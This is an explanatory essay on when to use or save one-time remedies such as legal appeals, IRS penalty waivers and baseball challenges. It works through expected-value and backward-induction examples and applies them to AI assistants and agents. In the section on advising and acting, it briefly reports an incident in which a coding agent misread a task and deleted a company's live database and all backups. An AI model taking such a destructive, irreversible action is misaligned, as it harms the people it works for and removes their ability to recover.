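# When AI Agents Should Use or Save One-Time Remedies

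## What a one-time remedy is, and what using it gives up

A one-time remedy is a protective or corrective action that, once used, is unavailable permanently or for a long time. Examples include a last appeal, a waiver of a tax penalty that the tax office grants once in several years, and an emergency stop on a plant that takes weeks to restart. People have always had to decide when to use such remedies, but they now also ask AI systems, some of which can trigger the remedy themselves. In either case, using the remedy today would do some good but usually means giving up the chance to use it later, when it might do more.

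The holder is the person or organisation the remedy belongs to, and an occasion is any situation where the holder could use it. The stakes of an occasion are how much better using the remedy would be than the next best option. A severe problem can therefore have low stakes if a phone call would fix it nearly as well.

### How remedies run out

Some remedies can be used only once in a lifetime. The Social Security Administration (2014) lets Americans who regret starting their public pension withdraw the application, but only once and only within 12 months of entitlement. They must repay the benefits they received and may apply again later, according to the agency's *Can I withdraw my Social Security retirement claim and reapply later*. Kiplinger's *Filed for Social Security Too Soon?* compares this with suspending benefits, which pensioners past full retirement age can do repeatedly and without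 repaying anything. For someone old enough to suspend, suspension may be the next best option, in which case the stakes of withdrawing are lower than they look.

Other remedies come once per case. A student who disputes an exam grade, for example, may get a single appeal for that exam and a fresh one for the next. Others come once per period, such as a bank's refund of one late fee a year. Still others, such as a fire extinguisher, physically run out.

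Antibiotics of last resort become less effective with use, even when supplies are plentiful, because each course of treatment gives bacteria another chance to evolve resistance. WHO's *Antibiotics groups* lists "Reserve" drugs for infections with multi-drug-resistant organisms, to use when the alternatives have failed or are unsuitable, and recommends monitoring their use so that they keep working. Resistance to more ordinary antibiotics is already widespread. PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* puts resistance to third-generation cephalosporins, the first-choice treatment for serious bloodstream infections, at more than 40% for *E. coli* and over 55% for *K. pneumoniae*. The patient who takes a last-resort drug gets the benefit, but much of the loss falls on later patients, so saving the drug is harder than keeping one's own appeal in reserve.

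Real rules mix these kinds. The best-documented mixture comes from baseball, where an umpire calls each pitch that the batter lets pass a "strike" if it crossed a defined zone and a "ball" if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send him to first base. Since 2026, players in the American major leagues have been able to challenge these calls, and a camera system makes the final ruling. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each team starts a game with two challenges, keeps a challenge that succeeds and loses one that fails, and a team that enters an extra inning with none left receives one. So only a failed challenge uses up the remedy. The case is valuable because researchers have tracking data for the calls that players let stand as well as the ones they contested, and hardly any other one-time remedy leaves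 such a record.

### Why institutions ration them

One reason to limit a remedy to a single use is that other people need to rely on a judgment or a grade, and they cannot while the loser may still reopen it. Another is that if appeals carried no penalty, the losing side would be tempted to appeal everything. Baseball addresses this by taking away a challenge only when the player turns out to be wrong.

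The time that reviews take is easier to measure. *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System*, an explainer on the league's website, reports an average of 4.1 challenges a game across 288 trial games in spring 2025, at 13.8 seconds each, or just under a minute a game. In *Challenge or Pass?*, Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026) counted 211,596 eligible tracked calls in 1,442 games, or about 147 a game. Reviewing them all at the same pace would take about 34 minutes a game. Lee and colleagues, drawing on an earlier history of the system, mention two other reasons for not reviewing every call, which are continuity with the way umpires already worked and a wish to keep the decision of when to challenge as part of the sport's gamesmanship.

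An unused remedy has value because its use is limited, whatever the reason for the limit. A player with unlimited challenges, and no penalty for using them, would contest every unfavorable call that had any chance of being reversed.

### Advising and acting

An AI assistant that advises the holder about a remedy can go wrong differently from an AI agent that can use it. In its document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives deleting files as an example of misunderstanding a task, and an incorrect medication dose as an example of understanding a task but executing it badly. To deal with misunderstandings, OpenAI wants the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and to ask. Yet in *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI also expects a model in agentic settings to fill in missing details itself, while carefully controlling side effects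 in the world. These instructions are in tension when the missing detail is whether the holder wants to use a one-time remedy.

Speed matters as well. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, describes a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that misread a routine task and deleted a rental-management company's live database and all its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. Bad advice can eventually do as much damage, but a person has to act on it first and may refuse.

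### When doing nothing is also final

It is sensible to hesitate before an ordinary irreversible act such as deleting a database, because the agent can still delete it tomorrow. An agent that refuses to do anything it cannot undo may be slow and annoying, but it loses little on tasks like this.

With a one-time remedy, the same caution can do harm, because the chance to use the remedy may pass. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues open with the example of Starling Marte of the Royals, who was batting in the first inning with two runners on base, two outs and two strikes. He let a pitch go by and the umpire called it a strike, though tracking data put the ball outside the zone. Marte had to challenge immediately. He didn't, so his team kept its challenge, but the inning ended with both runners stranded. By the study's estimate, a reversal would have been worth 0.782 runs, while losing one of the team's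 two challenges would have reduced its expected runs by 0.090. With those values, a challenge is worth making if its chance of success is above 10.3%. Under the study's model of eyesight, a player with an accurate but blurry impression of that pitch should have put the chance near 39%.

The pension withdrawal also expires, but more slowly. After 12 months, the holder can no longer use it, even if they had prudently saved it until then.

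Baseball players generally seem to challenge too rarely. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues computed the best challenge policy under their model from the first half of the 2026 season and applied it to 983 later games. It made 6.14 challenges a game across both teams, compared with the players' 4.59, and recovered 0.536 runs' worth of wrong calls, compared with their 0.452. Its success rate was *lower*, at 43.8% compared with 54.7%. (The study replays the pitches as they happened, so these figures measure the value of corrected calls, not the effect on final scores.) Someone who uses a remedy only when nearly certain will have a high success rate, but that rate leaves out the errors they didn't try to correct. Those errors are also hard to find afterwards because, as Lee and colleagues point out, observers can't tell from an unchallenged call whether the player agreed with the umpire, failed to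 notice the error, or noticed it and deliberately saved the challenge.

So the holder has to compare two quantities, because neither "when in doubt, do nothing" nor "use it if it helps" is enough to decide whether to use the remedy.

### A two-day example

Suppose a holder has one remedy, which they can use today or tomorrow and which expires tomorrow night. Using it today gains 40, in whatever unit the holder cares about. Tomorrow is equally likely to bring a serious problem, with stakes of 100, or a minor one, with stakes of 10.

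Start with tomorrow, since that is the easy part. There is no later day to save for, so the holder will use the remedy on whatever turns up. The expected gain is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55.

The saving value is the expected worth of still having the remedy after the present occasion. Here it is 55. Using the remedy today would do real good, worth 40, but the holder should save it because using it now would mean an expected net loss of 15.

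Half the time, the minor problem arrives, and the holder who saved has the bad luck to collect 10 after passing up 40. Saving was still the right choice given what the holder knew, and a single disappointing outcome is poor evidence that someone was wrong to save.

The calculation so far takes for granted that the remedy will still be there in the morning. Often that is doubtful. The institution may change its rules, the holder may stop qualifying, the equipment may fail. Call the probability that an unused remedy is still available next time its persistence, and suppose it is 70%. Then saving is worth

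0.7 × 55 = 38.5,

which is less than 40, and the holder should use the remedy today. Nothing about today's problem has changed, and neither have tomorrow's. The switch comes at a persistence of 40/55, or about 73%, so a holder who is unsure whether the figure is 65% or 80% does not yet know what to do and would do well to find out.

The threshold is the lowest stakes at which using the remedy beats saving it. Here it equals the saving value, which is 55 when the remedy is sure to survive and 38.5 when its persistence is 70%. With many occasions ahead, the threshold is harder to compute because each day's saving value depends on the next day's threshold. Using a remedy below the threshold is called premature use, and leaving it unused above the threshold is called hoarding.

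### State, policy, reward and discounting

Researchers who build agents describe such choices with standard terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical scores for its actions. The score at each step is the reward. The state is the information about the present situation on which the choice depends, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "Use the remedy today if the stakes are above 55." The goal is a policy with the highest expected total reward over time, which can mean giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

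Later rewards usually count for less. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, Murphy (2024) explains that a future reward is multiplied by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step until it arrives. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86. With a factor of zero, the agent is "completely myopic" and pursues only the immediate reward.

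A myopic choice takes the largest immediate gain and ignores the later options it removes. In the two-day example, a myopic agent compares 40 with nothing and uses the remedy. It would do the same if today's stakes were 1. When persistence is 70%, the myopic agent happens to act correctly, so one correct choice doesn't show that an agent has foresight.

Murphy notes that a discount factor reflects an assumption about survival, so a factor of 0.7 corresponds to a 30% chance that the interaction ends at the next step. A remedy with 70% persistence therefore affects the calculation exactly as a discount factor of 0.7 would. When both apply, they multiply. Suppose the holder has a discount factor of 0.9, because it somewhat prefers gains today, and the remedy has 80% persistence. Saving is worth 49.5 with the discount alone and 44 with the persistence alone, and both are more than the 40 from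 using the remedy now. With both factors, saving is worth only 39.6, so the holder should use the remedy now.

All of this depends on the agent's state recording whether the remedy is still available. Suppose the state includes only the day and the severity of the problem. The agent must then assign tomorrow the same value, V, whether or not it uses the remedy today. Using the remedy is worth 40 + V and saving it is worth 0 + V, so the agent uses it regardless of the size of V. If the state also records whether the remedy is available, using it is worth 40 + 0 and saving it is worth 0 + 55, so saving is better. Without that information, the agent behaves myopically even if its discount factor is 1, because its state doesn't represent what it gives up by using the remedy.

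The solution is to add information to the state. Murphy observes that this is always possible, if necessary by including the entire past. For one-time remedies, it is often enough to include the number left and some measure of the time remaining. The baseball policy of Pipping-Gamón and colleagues uses the number of challenges left, the stage of the game, and whether the team is batting or fielding. The number of challenges left makes a large difference. When a home batter in the first inning with nobody out faces a call whose reversal would gain 0.10 runs, a challenge is worthwhile above about 47% confidence that the call will be overturned if the team has two challenges left, and above 61% if it has one. Both thresholds fall as the regulation innings run down.

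Wang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Exploration in Resource-Restricted Reinforcement Learning*, also added the remaining quantity to the state, for agents with supplies that do not refill during a task. In one of their test problems, a simulated car must carry goods up a mountain and unload them at the top. Under several standard learning methods, the car tended to use up the goods low on the slope, and often climbed much higher afterwards with nothing left to deliver.

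## Checking the rules: what uses a remedy up, and which remedy to use first

To keep track of whether a remedy is still available, an agent has to know what would use it up. It needs the answers to six questions before it calculates anything:

1. What counts as using the remedy?
2. Does an attempt count if it fails, or if the holder withdraws it?
3. When does the remedy come back, if ever?
4. When does it expire unused?
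5. What exceptions are there?
6. What else would solve the problem?

One wrong answer can reverse the decision. In the two-day example, saving the remedy was worth 55 only because it lasted until tomorrow night. If it expired tonight, saving it would be worth nothing.

The rules for three legal remedies show how much the answers vary. In the United States, a state prisoner who has lost in the state courts can file a habeas petition, which asks a federal court to decide whether the imprisonment is lawful. Someone the US government has ordered to leave the country can file a motion to reopen the case in light of new facts. In England and Wales, people with problem debts can apply through a debt adviser for Breathing Space, a 60-day pause on enforcement and on most interest and fees. The habeas answers below come from the Supreme Court's decision in *Rivers v. Guerrero* (2025), the answers on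 motions to reopen come from the Immigration and Nationality Act and its regulations, and the Breathing Space answers come from the 2020 regulations that set it up.

| | Habeas petition | Motion to reopen | Standard Breathing Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as use | Final judgment on the first petition | Filing the motion | Entering the moratorium |
| Does failure count? | Yes, once the court has ruled on the merits | Yes | Yes, even if no debt solution follows |
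| When it returns | Never, apart from the exceptions | Never, apart from the exceptions | After 12 months |
| When it expires | Usually one year after direct appeals end | Usually 90 days after the final removal order | No fixed date, but the debtor must still be eligible |
| Main exceptions | A new, retroactive constitutional rule, or previously undiscoverable facts that would establish innocence | Asylum claims based on changed conditions in the home country; one extra motion for some victims of domestic abuse | A separate version for people in mental health crisis treatment, with no limit on repeat use |
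| What else might work | Amending the first petition before judgment | A motion that the government agrees to join | Asking creditors directly for more time |

### When an attempt counts

*Rivers* depended on the first question. A Texas jury convicted Danny Rivers of sexually abusing a child and related offences, and he filed his first federal petition in August 2017. The district court denied it in September 2018. While his appeal was pending, Rivers obtained his trial lawyer's file, which contained a state investigator's report that he thought would help him. The appeals court refused to add the report to the record or send the case back, so he filed another petition. He argued that it shouldn't count as a second one because the first was still under appeal.

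The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The limit generally applies once the district court has entered judgment on the first petition, regardless of any appeal. The justices reasoned that the limit is meant to save courts' time and let state judgments become final, but if it applied only after the appeal ended, a petitioner could keep filing new claims until then.

So filing a habeas petition does not immediately use up the chance to raise new claims. Rivers had about 13 months between filing and judgment in which an amended petition would not have counted as a second one. A motion to correct the judgment, filed within 28 days of it, doesn't count either. After those 28 days, a filing that adds a new ground for relief, or attacks the court's ruling on the merits, counts as a second petition, even if an assistant titles it a "motion for relief from judgment" to get around the limit.

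Withdrawn attempts are harder to classify. If the test is a judgment on the merits, a petition withdrawn before any judgment should not count, but *Rivers* did not decide that point. The Court also declined to decide whether a request to amend the first petition is inherently different from a new application. It noted that Rivers had never asked the district court for an "indicative ruling", in which a judge states how they would rule if the appeals court returned the case. Nobody knows whether that would have worked, but he could have tried it before filing again.

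A motion to reopen leaves less room to fix mistakes because every motion filed counts toward the limit. Someone with half their evidence on day 20 of the 90 days usually has good reason to spend some of the remaining 70 collecting the rest. With Breathing Space, a debtor can choose when the 60-day pause starts but can't slow it down. A debtor who enters before gathering their bank statements may spend much of the pause doing so, and cannot get another standard moratorium for a year.

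### A remedy used three years too early

Michael Bowe's case shows how exceptions can fail to help someone who used a remedy too early. Bowe is a federal prisoner, so he files motions under a related statute with a similar limit. He is serving 24 years, ten of them for using a gun in a "crime of violence". Federal law had two definitions of that phrase, and the ten years were valid if his robbery offences met either one.

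In 2016, Bowe filed his first motion, arguing that one of the definitions was unconstitutionally vague. The district court denied the motion, partly because it found that his attempted robbery met the other definition. In 2019, the Supreme Court held in a different case that the definition Bowe had attacked was too vague. In 2022, it held that attempted robbery of this kind did not meet the other definition. If a court sentenced him today, he probably wouldn't get the extra ten years.

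By then Bowe needed permission from an appeals court to file again. The court refused in 2019 because, under its own precedents, attempted robbery still met the surviving definition. After the 2022 ruling removed that obstacle, the court refused again. It concluded that the 2022 ruling had not announced a new *constitutional* rule, which the exception requires. It also dismissed his argument based on the 2019 ruling because he had already made it in his earlier request for permission, so that request counted against him even though it had been refused.

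The Supreme Court corrected the second of these in *Bowe v. United States* (2026), by five votes to four. The ban on repeating an old claim applies only to state prisoners. Six federal appeals courts had been applying it to federal prisoners and three had not, so until January 2026 whether a failed attempt counted depended on where the prisoner's case came from. Bowe's new motion must still fit one of the two exceptions for federal prisoners, which the justices left for the appeals court to decide. They expected very few claims to get through.

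Bowe can't fairly be blamed for not waiting, because he could not have known in 2016 how the later cases would come out, and federal prisoners also face a filing deadline. But the exceptions were a poor substitute for an unused first motion. An adviser who tells a prisoner, "You can always go back if the law changes," makes the exception sound much wider than it is.

### Two ways to remove a tax penalty

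The sixth question, what else would work, matters even when the holder is certain to get the remedy. If two remedies would solve the problem and only one runs out, it is usually better to try the other first. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), does the reverse with penalties for lateness.

Congress provided one remedy, relief for "reasonable cause", for taxpayers who took ordinary care but could not comply because of circumstances beyond their control, such as a serious illness. A taxpayer can get it repeatedly but must persuade the IRS each time. According to *IRS Introduces Automatic Exemption from Penalty and Phases Out First-Time Abatement* (2026), from TXCPA, the Texas accountants' society, this relief has been uncertain and can require substantial documentation.

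The other remedy, First Time Abate, is a waiver for people with a good record, whatever the reason they were late. It began with a proposal for what the National Taxpayer Advocate, head of an independent office inside the IRS, called a "one-time-stupid-act" provision. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The Systemic First Time Abatement Policy Currently Under Consideration by the IRS* retells her example from 2001. A taxpayer posted his return on time with a cheque for $200,000, but put $1.40 of stamps on an envelope that needed $1.50. The return came back, he posted it again six days after the deadline, and the IRS charged him $10,000 for filing late, plus a penalty for paying late. His mistake with the stamps did not count as reasonable cause. The IRS adopted the waiver soon afterwards.

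Taxpayers had to ask for first-time abatement, and many didn't know it existed. A 2012 government audit found that about 1.65 million individuals qualified for tax year 2010 but only about 8% of them got the relief, according to *Failure to file IRS Form 3520 Reasonable Cause Penalty Relief*, an article by the law firm Farrell Fritz. Penalty notices did not mention it. The criteria used to appear only in the IRS's internal staff manual, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA pushes IRS to ease and expand first‑time abatement rules*.

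On 8 July 2026, the IRS (2026) announced that it would replace First Time Abate with the Automatic Exemption from Penalty. Its computers now check the taxpayer's record while processing a late return. If the record is good enough, the IRS never charges the penalty and sends a letter explaining why. The taxpayer does not have to do anything.

The exemption covers penalties for filing late, paying late and depositing payroll or similar taxes late. The amount doesn't matter. IRS's *Administrative penalty relief* sets out the record required:

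- The taxpayer filed the same type of return on time for the previous three years, or for 12 consecutive quarters if the return is quarterly.
- The IRS charged no penalty in that period, apart from the penalty for underpaying estimated tax. A penalty that it later removed for reasonable cause, or because of its own error, does not spoil the record.

As generally described, the exemption also requires the taxpayer to have paid any tax due on time in those years. Businesses must meet further conditions, including having had fewer than four waivers of the deposit penalty in the same period. Returns filed only after particular events, such as estate and gift tax returns, do not qualify. The IRS fact sheet *Automatic Exemption from Penalty* (2026) also excludes penalties for inaccurate returns.

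One use of the new exemption covers one tax period. Under the old waiver, a taxpayer could get relief, then have to ask again if the IRS found more tax owing and charged another penalty for the same period. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Long-Awaited Taxpayer Win* (2026) predicts that the new exemption will prevent this. The exemption doesn't extend to neighbouring periods, though. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the American Institute of CPAs, an accountants' association, had asked for relief across several periods when a single error causes all the failures.

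### Why the waiver cannot simply be saved

A taxpayer who pays a small penalty to save the waiver for a worse one loses access to the waiver, just as if they had used it, because a penalty that isn't removed spoils the three-year record. The only way to save the waiver is to get the penalty removed on other grounds, which for most people means showing reasonable cause.

The order of the remedies is therefore the decision that matters, and the IRS has long put the waiver ahead of reasonable cause. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the sequence in the staff manual at the time was to correct any IRS error, apply exceptions in statutes and regulations, apply administrative waivers, and only then consider reasonable cause. A taxpayer who asked for relief on grounds of reasonable cause could therefore receive the waiver instead.

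The 2026 blog post by the National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, illustrates the harm with a taxpayer who is late twice. In Year 1, the taxpayer has reasonable cause, but the IRS automatically applies the exemption. In Year 3, the taxpayer is late again without a good excuse and has to pay the penalty because the exemption has been used. If the IRS had granted reasonable cause in Year 1, the exemption would have covered Year 3, and the taxpayer would have owed no penalty in either year.

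Lawyers disagree about how much control taxpayers lost in the 2026 change. Gordon Law's *IRS Replaces First Time Abate With Automatic Penalty Relief (AEP)* argues that taxpayers used to be able to request reasonable cause and reserve the waiver, and that automation has ended this kind of planning. The Advocate's account of the old order suggests they had less control than that, since the IRS would often try the waiver first whatever they requested. Older guidance from the Taxpayer Advocate Service describes the same order in the software IRS staff used when deciding on relief. Some taxpayers may have saved the waiver despite this default.

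The example also depends on one reading of the eligibility rule. The IRS requires three years of on-time filing *and* a record with no penalties except those that have been removed. Read literally, a late return in Year 1 fails the first condition even if the IRS excuses it for reasonable cause. The taxpayer would then be ineligible in Year 3 whichever remedy they used first. The Advocate and the accountants both assume that an excused late return does not affect eligibility, which fits the exception for penalties removed for reasonable cause and the way the old waiver worked. They are probably right, but asking for reasonable cause first has an advantage only if they are, so an assistant should confirm this before recommending that anyone gather medical records.

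### What the order is worth

Suppose a taxpayer with a clean record files late because of an illness. They think there is a 70% chance that the IRS will accept reasonable cause, and a 20% chance that they will face a $900 penalty within the next three years with no excuse for it. Assume that they can try reasonable cause first and use the waiver if the IRS says no, and that an excused late return leaves the record clean.

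Today's penalty disappears in either order, so only the later one matters. If the taxpayer uses the waiver now, the expected cost of the later penalty is

0.2 × $900 = $180.

If they try reasonable cause first, there is a 70% chance that the waiver will still be there to cover it. Asking for reasonable cause first is therefore worth

0.7 × $180 = $126,

less the effort. Someone who can put the evidence together in two hours, and values their time at $30 an hour, comes out $66 ahead. Someone who pays an accountant $200 to do it loses $74.

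The size of today's penalty doesn't affect the calculation, because the taxpayer can fall back on the waiver whether they owe $300 or $30,000. But if a refusal also meant losing the waiver, for instance because a deadline passed during the argument, the taxpayer would have a 30% chance of having to pay today's penalty. Trying reasonable cause first would then make sense only if that penalty were below $420, even before counting the effort. An assistant should first check whether the waiver would still be available after a refusal, since this matters more than whether the chance of success is 65% or 75%.

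If the taxpayer thinks there is an 80% chance that the relief will still exist in its present form when they need it, the $126 falls to about $101. That doubt is reasonable because the IRS has just redesigned the programme.

### Substitution, and who pays for it

Under the new system, however, the taxpayer cannot try reasonable cause first, because the IRS applies the exemption before there is a penalty to contest. Some advisers still recommend starting with reasonable cause. Thomson Reuters' *The Automatic Exemption from Penalty (AEP) Program*, for example, suggests that a taxpayer with a strong reasonable-cause argument may want to pursue it to preserve the exemption. The reasoning is sound, but the programme as the Advocate describes it gives taxpayers little opportunity to do this.

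Collins wants the IRS to let taxpayers substitute reasonable cause for the exemption when the facts support it. AICPA (2026), the accountants' association, made much the same request in March, asking that taxpayers be able to reverse automatic relief and save it "for a future need". Collins writes that before the launch, IRS leaders agreed in writing to an approach that would preserve reasonable cause, then changed course. She says she understands the agency's concern that considering reasonable cause may take more resources, but objects to letting an administrative waiver displace relief that Congress wrote into law.

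Neither side disputes that automation helps many people. Nearly 220,000 taxpayers got the old waiver in fiscal year 2025. The Taxpayer Advocate Service estimates that more than 1.5 million, about seven times as many, would have got relief if the automatic system had been running. Most of the additional people would never have asked for relief, so without automation they would have got none. Using the remedy for them at the first opportunity would have been a large improvement, even if that was sometimes the wrong occasion.

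The amounts involved also partly support the agency's position. When the IRS was considering automation several years ago, it expected 1.35 million additional waivers worth $261 million a year, according to the older Taxpayer Advocate Service blog. That is about $193 each. If the later penalty in the example were $193 instead of $900, the right order would be worth only $27. Reading a doctor's letter and deciding whether the illness was serious enough could easily cost the IRS more than that.

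But this is a weak argument against substitution on request. The taxpayers who would ask are mostly those who have larger penalties or already have good evidence, and the IRS would not have to review 1.5 million cases to help them. Settling the dispute requires knowing how many would ask, and neither of the Advocate's blogs includes that number.

The older blog also describes an idea that takes less work, which its author called "a Rube Goldberg contraption". The IRS would apply the waiver automatically in Year 1. If the taxpayer was late again in Year 3, they could show that they had reasonable cause in Year 1, and the IRS would grant the waiver for Year 3. Nobody would have to argue about reasonable cause unless a second penalty arrived.

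With the same assumptions as before, and $100 of effort, requesting substitution in Year 1 is worth $126 − $100 = $26. Waiting until there is a second penalty is worth

0.2 × (0.7 × $900 − $100) = $106.

The taxpayer and the IRS each do the work only one time in five. Evidence gets harder to find after two years, but in this example arguing straight away would be better only if waiting cut the chance of success from 70% to below about 26%. The taxpayer could also collect the doctor's letter in Year 1 and keep it, which takes less work than making the whole case. The IRS opposed the older proposals, saying they would need more staff time and cancel some of the savings from automation. This version should add fairly little work.

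### Whether language models get such rules right

An assistant can do this arithmetic correctly and still give bad advice if it has the rule wrong. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which look up legal documents before answering. The tools still gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support what they said, on between 17% and 33% of the questions. GPT-4 made more such errors when working without a legal database, so looking up documents reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

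Those tests date from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the percentages are a poor guide to a current assistant. The tests also covered legal research in general, so an assistant could do very well on them and still be unreliable on the checklist's narrow questions, where a single date or exception decides the answer.

Recent rule changes can make an assistant's advice outdated. A model that learned the law before January 2026 might tell a federal prisoner that he cannot repeat an old claim, which was correct in much of the country until *Bowe*. The tax rules are harder to apply because the old and new versions overlap. Going by the IRS fact sheet, "Call and ask for First Time Abate" is good advice for an eligible 2024 return and for a 2025 return that the IRS processed before the new system started. It is wrong for a return originally due on or after 1 January 2027,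 for which the old waiver no longer exists. If a user asks only "Can I get my late-filing penalty removed?", the assistant still needs to know the tax year and, for a 2025 return, when the IRS processed it.

Looking up the rule solves part of this problem, but an agent may then retrieve a false statement from a reliable source. One IRS publication includes the statement that a taxpayer who misses out on the exemption "has no other options for relief", followed by a correction that the taxpayer can still request relief for reasonable cause or appeal. The two appear to be part of a list of myths and facts, which a human reader would recognize from the layout. Software that extracts the text without the layout could give a model only the myth, attributed to the IRS.

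An assistant can state the rule correctly and still not know whether a particular person has already used the remedy. Gordon Law says that the exemption depends on the IRS's record of the taxpayer's compliance, which can contain mistakes, and that taxpayers can't confirm in advance that they qualify. Because the exemption is automatic, they may also have used it without noticing. The best evidence is the letter the IRS sends when it applies the exemption, so an assistant should ask whether one has arrived in the last three years before telling anyone that the exemption is still available.

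## Calculating how high the stakes must be

Once an assistant knows the rules and knows that the remedy is still available, it can calculate the threshold by backward induction. This method extends the two-day example to any number of occasions. It starts with the last occasion and works back to the present, one occasion at a time.

### One remedy and six occasions

Suppose an agent has a one-time remedy and will have six occasions to use it. The roll of a fair die sets the stakes of each occasion, and the agent sees the roll before deciding whether to use the remedy. The remedy is certain to last until the sixth roll, and later gains count as much as earlier ones.

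On the last roll, the holder uses the remedy on whatever comes up, so it is worth the average roll, 3.50. With two rolls left, waiting is therefore worth 3.50. The holder should use the remedy on a 4, 5 or 6 and wait on a 1, 2 or 3, which makes the remedy worth

(4 + 5 + 6 + 3 × 3.50) / 6 = 4.25.

With three rolls left, waiting is worth 4.25, so a 4 is no longer good enough. The holder uses the remedy only on a 5 or 6, and it is worth

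(5 + 6 + 4 × 4.25) / 6 = 4.67.

The same step gives 4.94 with four rolls left, 5.13 with five and 5.27 with six.

The holder compares each roll with what the remedy would be worth if saved. On the first roll that is 5.13, so the holder should use it only on a 6. A 5 is enough on the second, third and fourth rolls, and a 4 is enough on the fifth. On the last roll, the holder should use it whatever the number.

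A myopic holder, who uses the remedy on the first roll, gets 3.50 on average. A holder who insists on a 6 throughout gets 3.99, and about a third of the time never uses the remedy. Insisting on a 6 for five rolls and then accepting anything on the last raises the average to 5.00. Waiting for a 5 or 6 and accepting anything on the last roll raises it to 5.24, less than 1% short of the best policy. So a roughly correct threshold is nearly as good as an exact one, provided the holder drops it at the deadline.

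Doubts about whether the remedy will persist lower the threshold here too. If there is a 10% chance of losing it between rolls, waiting on the first roll is worth only 4.05, so a 5 is enough to use the remedy from the start, and a 4 is enough from the third roll on.

### When there is no last occasion

Many remedies have no fixed deadline, so there is no last occasion to start from. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, give a model for this case. They had a different kind of single-use resource in mind, but the mathematics applies to anything that its owner may lose by using it. It needs four inputs:

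- the stakes, *s*, which the holder knows for the present occasion but not for later ones, although the holder does know how likely each level is
- the discount factor, *w*
- the persistence, *P*
- the chance that the remedy survives being used, *S*

The holder picks a threshold, *T*, and uses the remedy whenever the stakes reach it. Let *p* be the probability that they do, and *G* the average stakes on the occasions when they do. For a die and a threshold of 5, *p* is 1/3 and *G* is 5.5. The value of the remedy, *V*, is then

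V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV.

The first part covers occasions when the holder uses the remedy, gains *G* on average, and still has it next time with probability *S*. The second part covers occasions when the holder saves it and still has it next time with probability *P*. Since *V* appears on both sides, some rearranging is necessary:

V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)].

The best threshold *T* maximizes *V*. Raising *T* increases *G* and reduces *p*, so the holder gains more from each use but waits longer for it.

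A simpler way to apply the result follows from comparing the two choices directly. On an occasion with stakes *s*, using the remedy is worth *s* + *wSV* and saving it is worth *wPV*. Using it is therefore at least as good when

s ≥ w(P − S)V.

The difference *P* − *S* is how much using the remedy lowers the chance of having it next time. If use doesn't lower that chance at all, the threshold is zero and the holder should use the remedy whenever it helps. (If use makes a remedy stronger, the threshold is below zero.)

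For a remedy that never survives use, *S* is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a persistence of 0.9 and the ordinary die, the remedy is worth 4.11 at a threshold of 3, 4.20 at a threshold of 4, and 3.99 at a threshold of 5. The best of these thresholds is 4. The direct rule gives the same threshold, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 4.20 is 3.40 and the lowest roll above that is a 4. If the persistence is only 0.5, the holder should use the remedy on a roll of 2 or higher. If the remedy is certain to last, the holder should wait for a roll of 5 or higher.

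Unlike in the six-roll example, these thresholds stay the same however long the holder has waited, because no occasion is closer to the end than any other. Even a holder who follows the best policy may lose the remedy without using it.

In Axelrod and Iliev's own worked example, the remedy sometimes survives being used. They set *S* at half of *P*, and the lowest roll that justifies using the remedy is 3 when the persistence is 0.9 and 4 when it is 1. Both thresholds are one lower than for a remedy that never survives use.

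Other remedies come back on a known date, as Breathing Space does after 12 months, and the same comparison works for them. Suppose a remedy is certain to last until the holder uses it, and comes back three occasions after each use. Using it is worth *s* + *w*³*V* and saving it is worth *wV*. With the die and a discount factor of 0.9, the remedy is worth 14.0 because the holder can use it repeatedly, but the threshold is only 2.4. A remedy can therefore be very valuable to own and still not be worth saving for long, because the threshold depends on how much of that value one use takes away.

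### Rare, very large stakes

Axelrod and Iliev also consider a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so that the worst troubles are far more serious than typical ones. They conclude that the more skewed the stakes, the higher the best threshold. For a remedy that use always destroys, with a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest stakes worth using it on are:

| Persistence | Faces worth 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Faces worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
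|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 5 | 32 |

With a persistence of 0.5, the holder of the ordinary die uses the remedy on five of the six faces, and the holder of the skewed die uses it on three. When the remedy is certain to last, the holder of the skewed die waits for the top face, which takes six rolls on average. If every occasion has the same stakes, the holder should use the remedy immediately because waiting gains nothing.

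Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* objects that the model defines stakes too vaguely, that people in a polarised political setting think every situation has high stakes, and that the model leaves out later losses from using the resource. Defining stakes as the gain over the next best course partly answers these objections, because that gain should already include any later losses, but it doesn't stop people from exaggerating the stakes. An agent that rates every problem 6 out of 6 will use the remedy at the first opportunity, however carefully it calculates the threshold.

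Their objection that the model treats each occasion as independent of the last is harder to answer. In practice, successive problems are usually similar. If a problem changes slowly, six occasions may amount to only two or three independent rolls, and the holder should use the remedy at lower stakes than the six-roll calculation suggests. But if a mild problem often develops into a severe one, the holder should be more willing to save the remedy. Assuming independence can therefore make the threshold too high or too low, so an agent has to know which kind of problem it faces.

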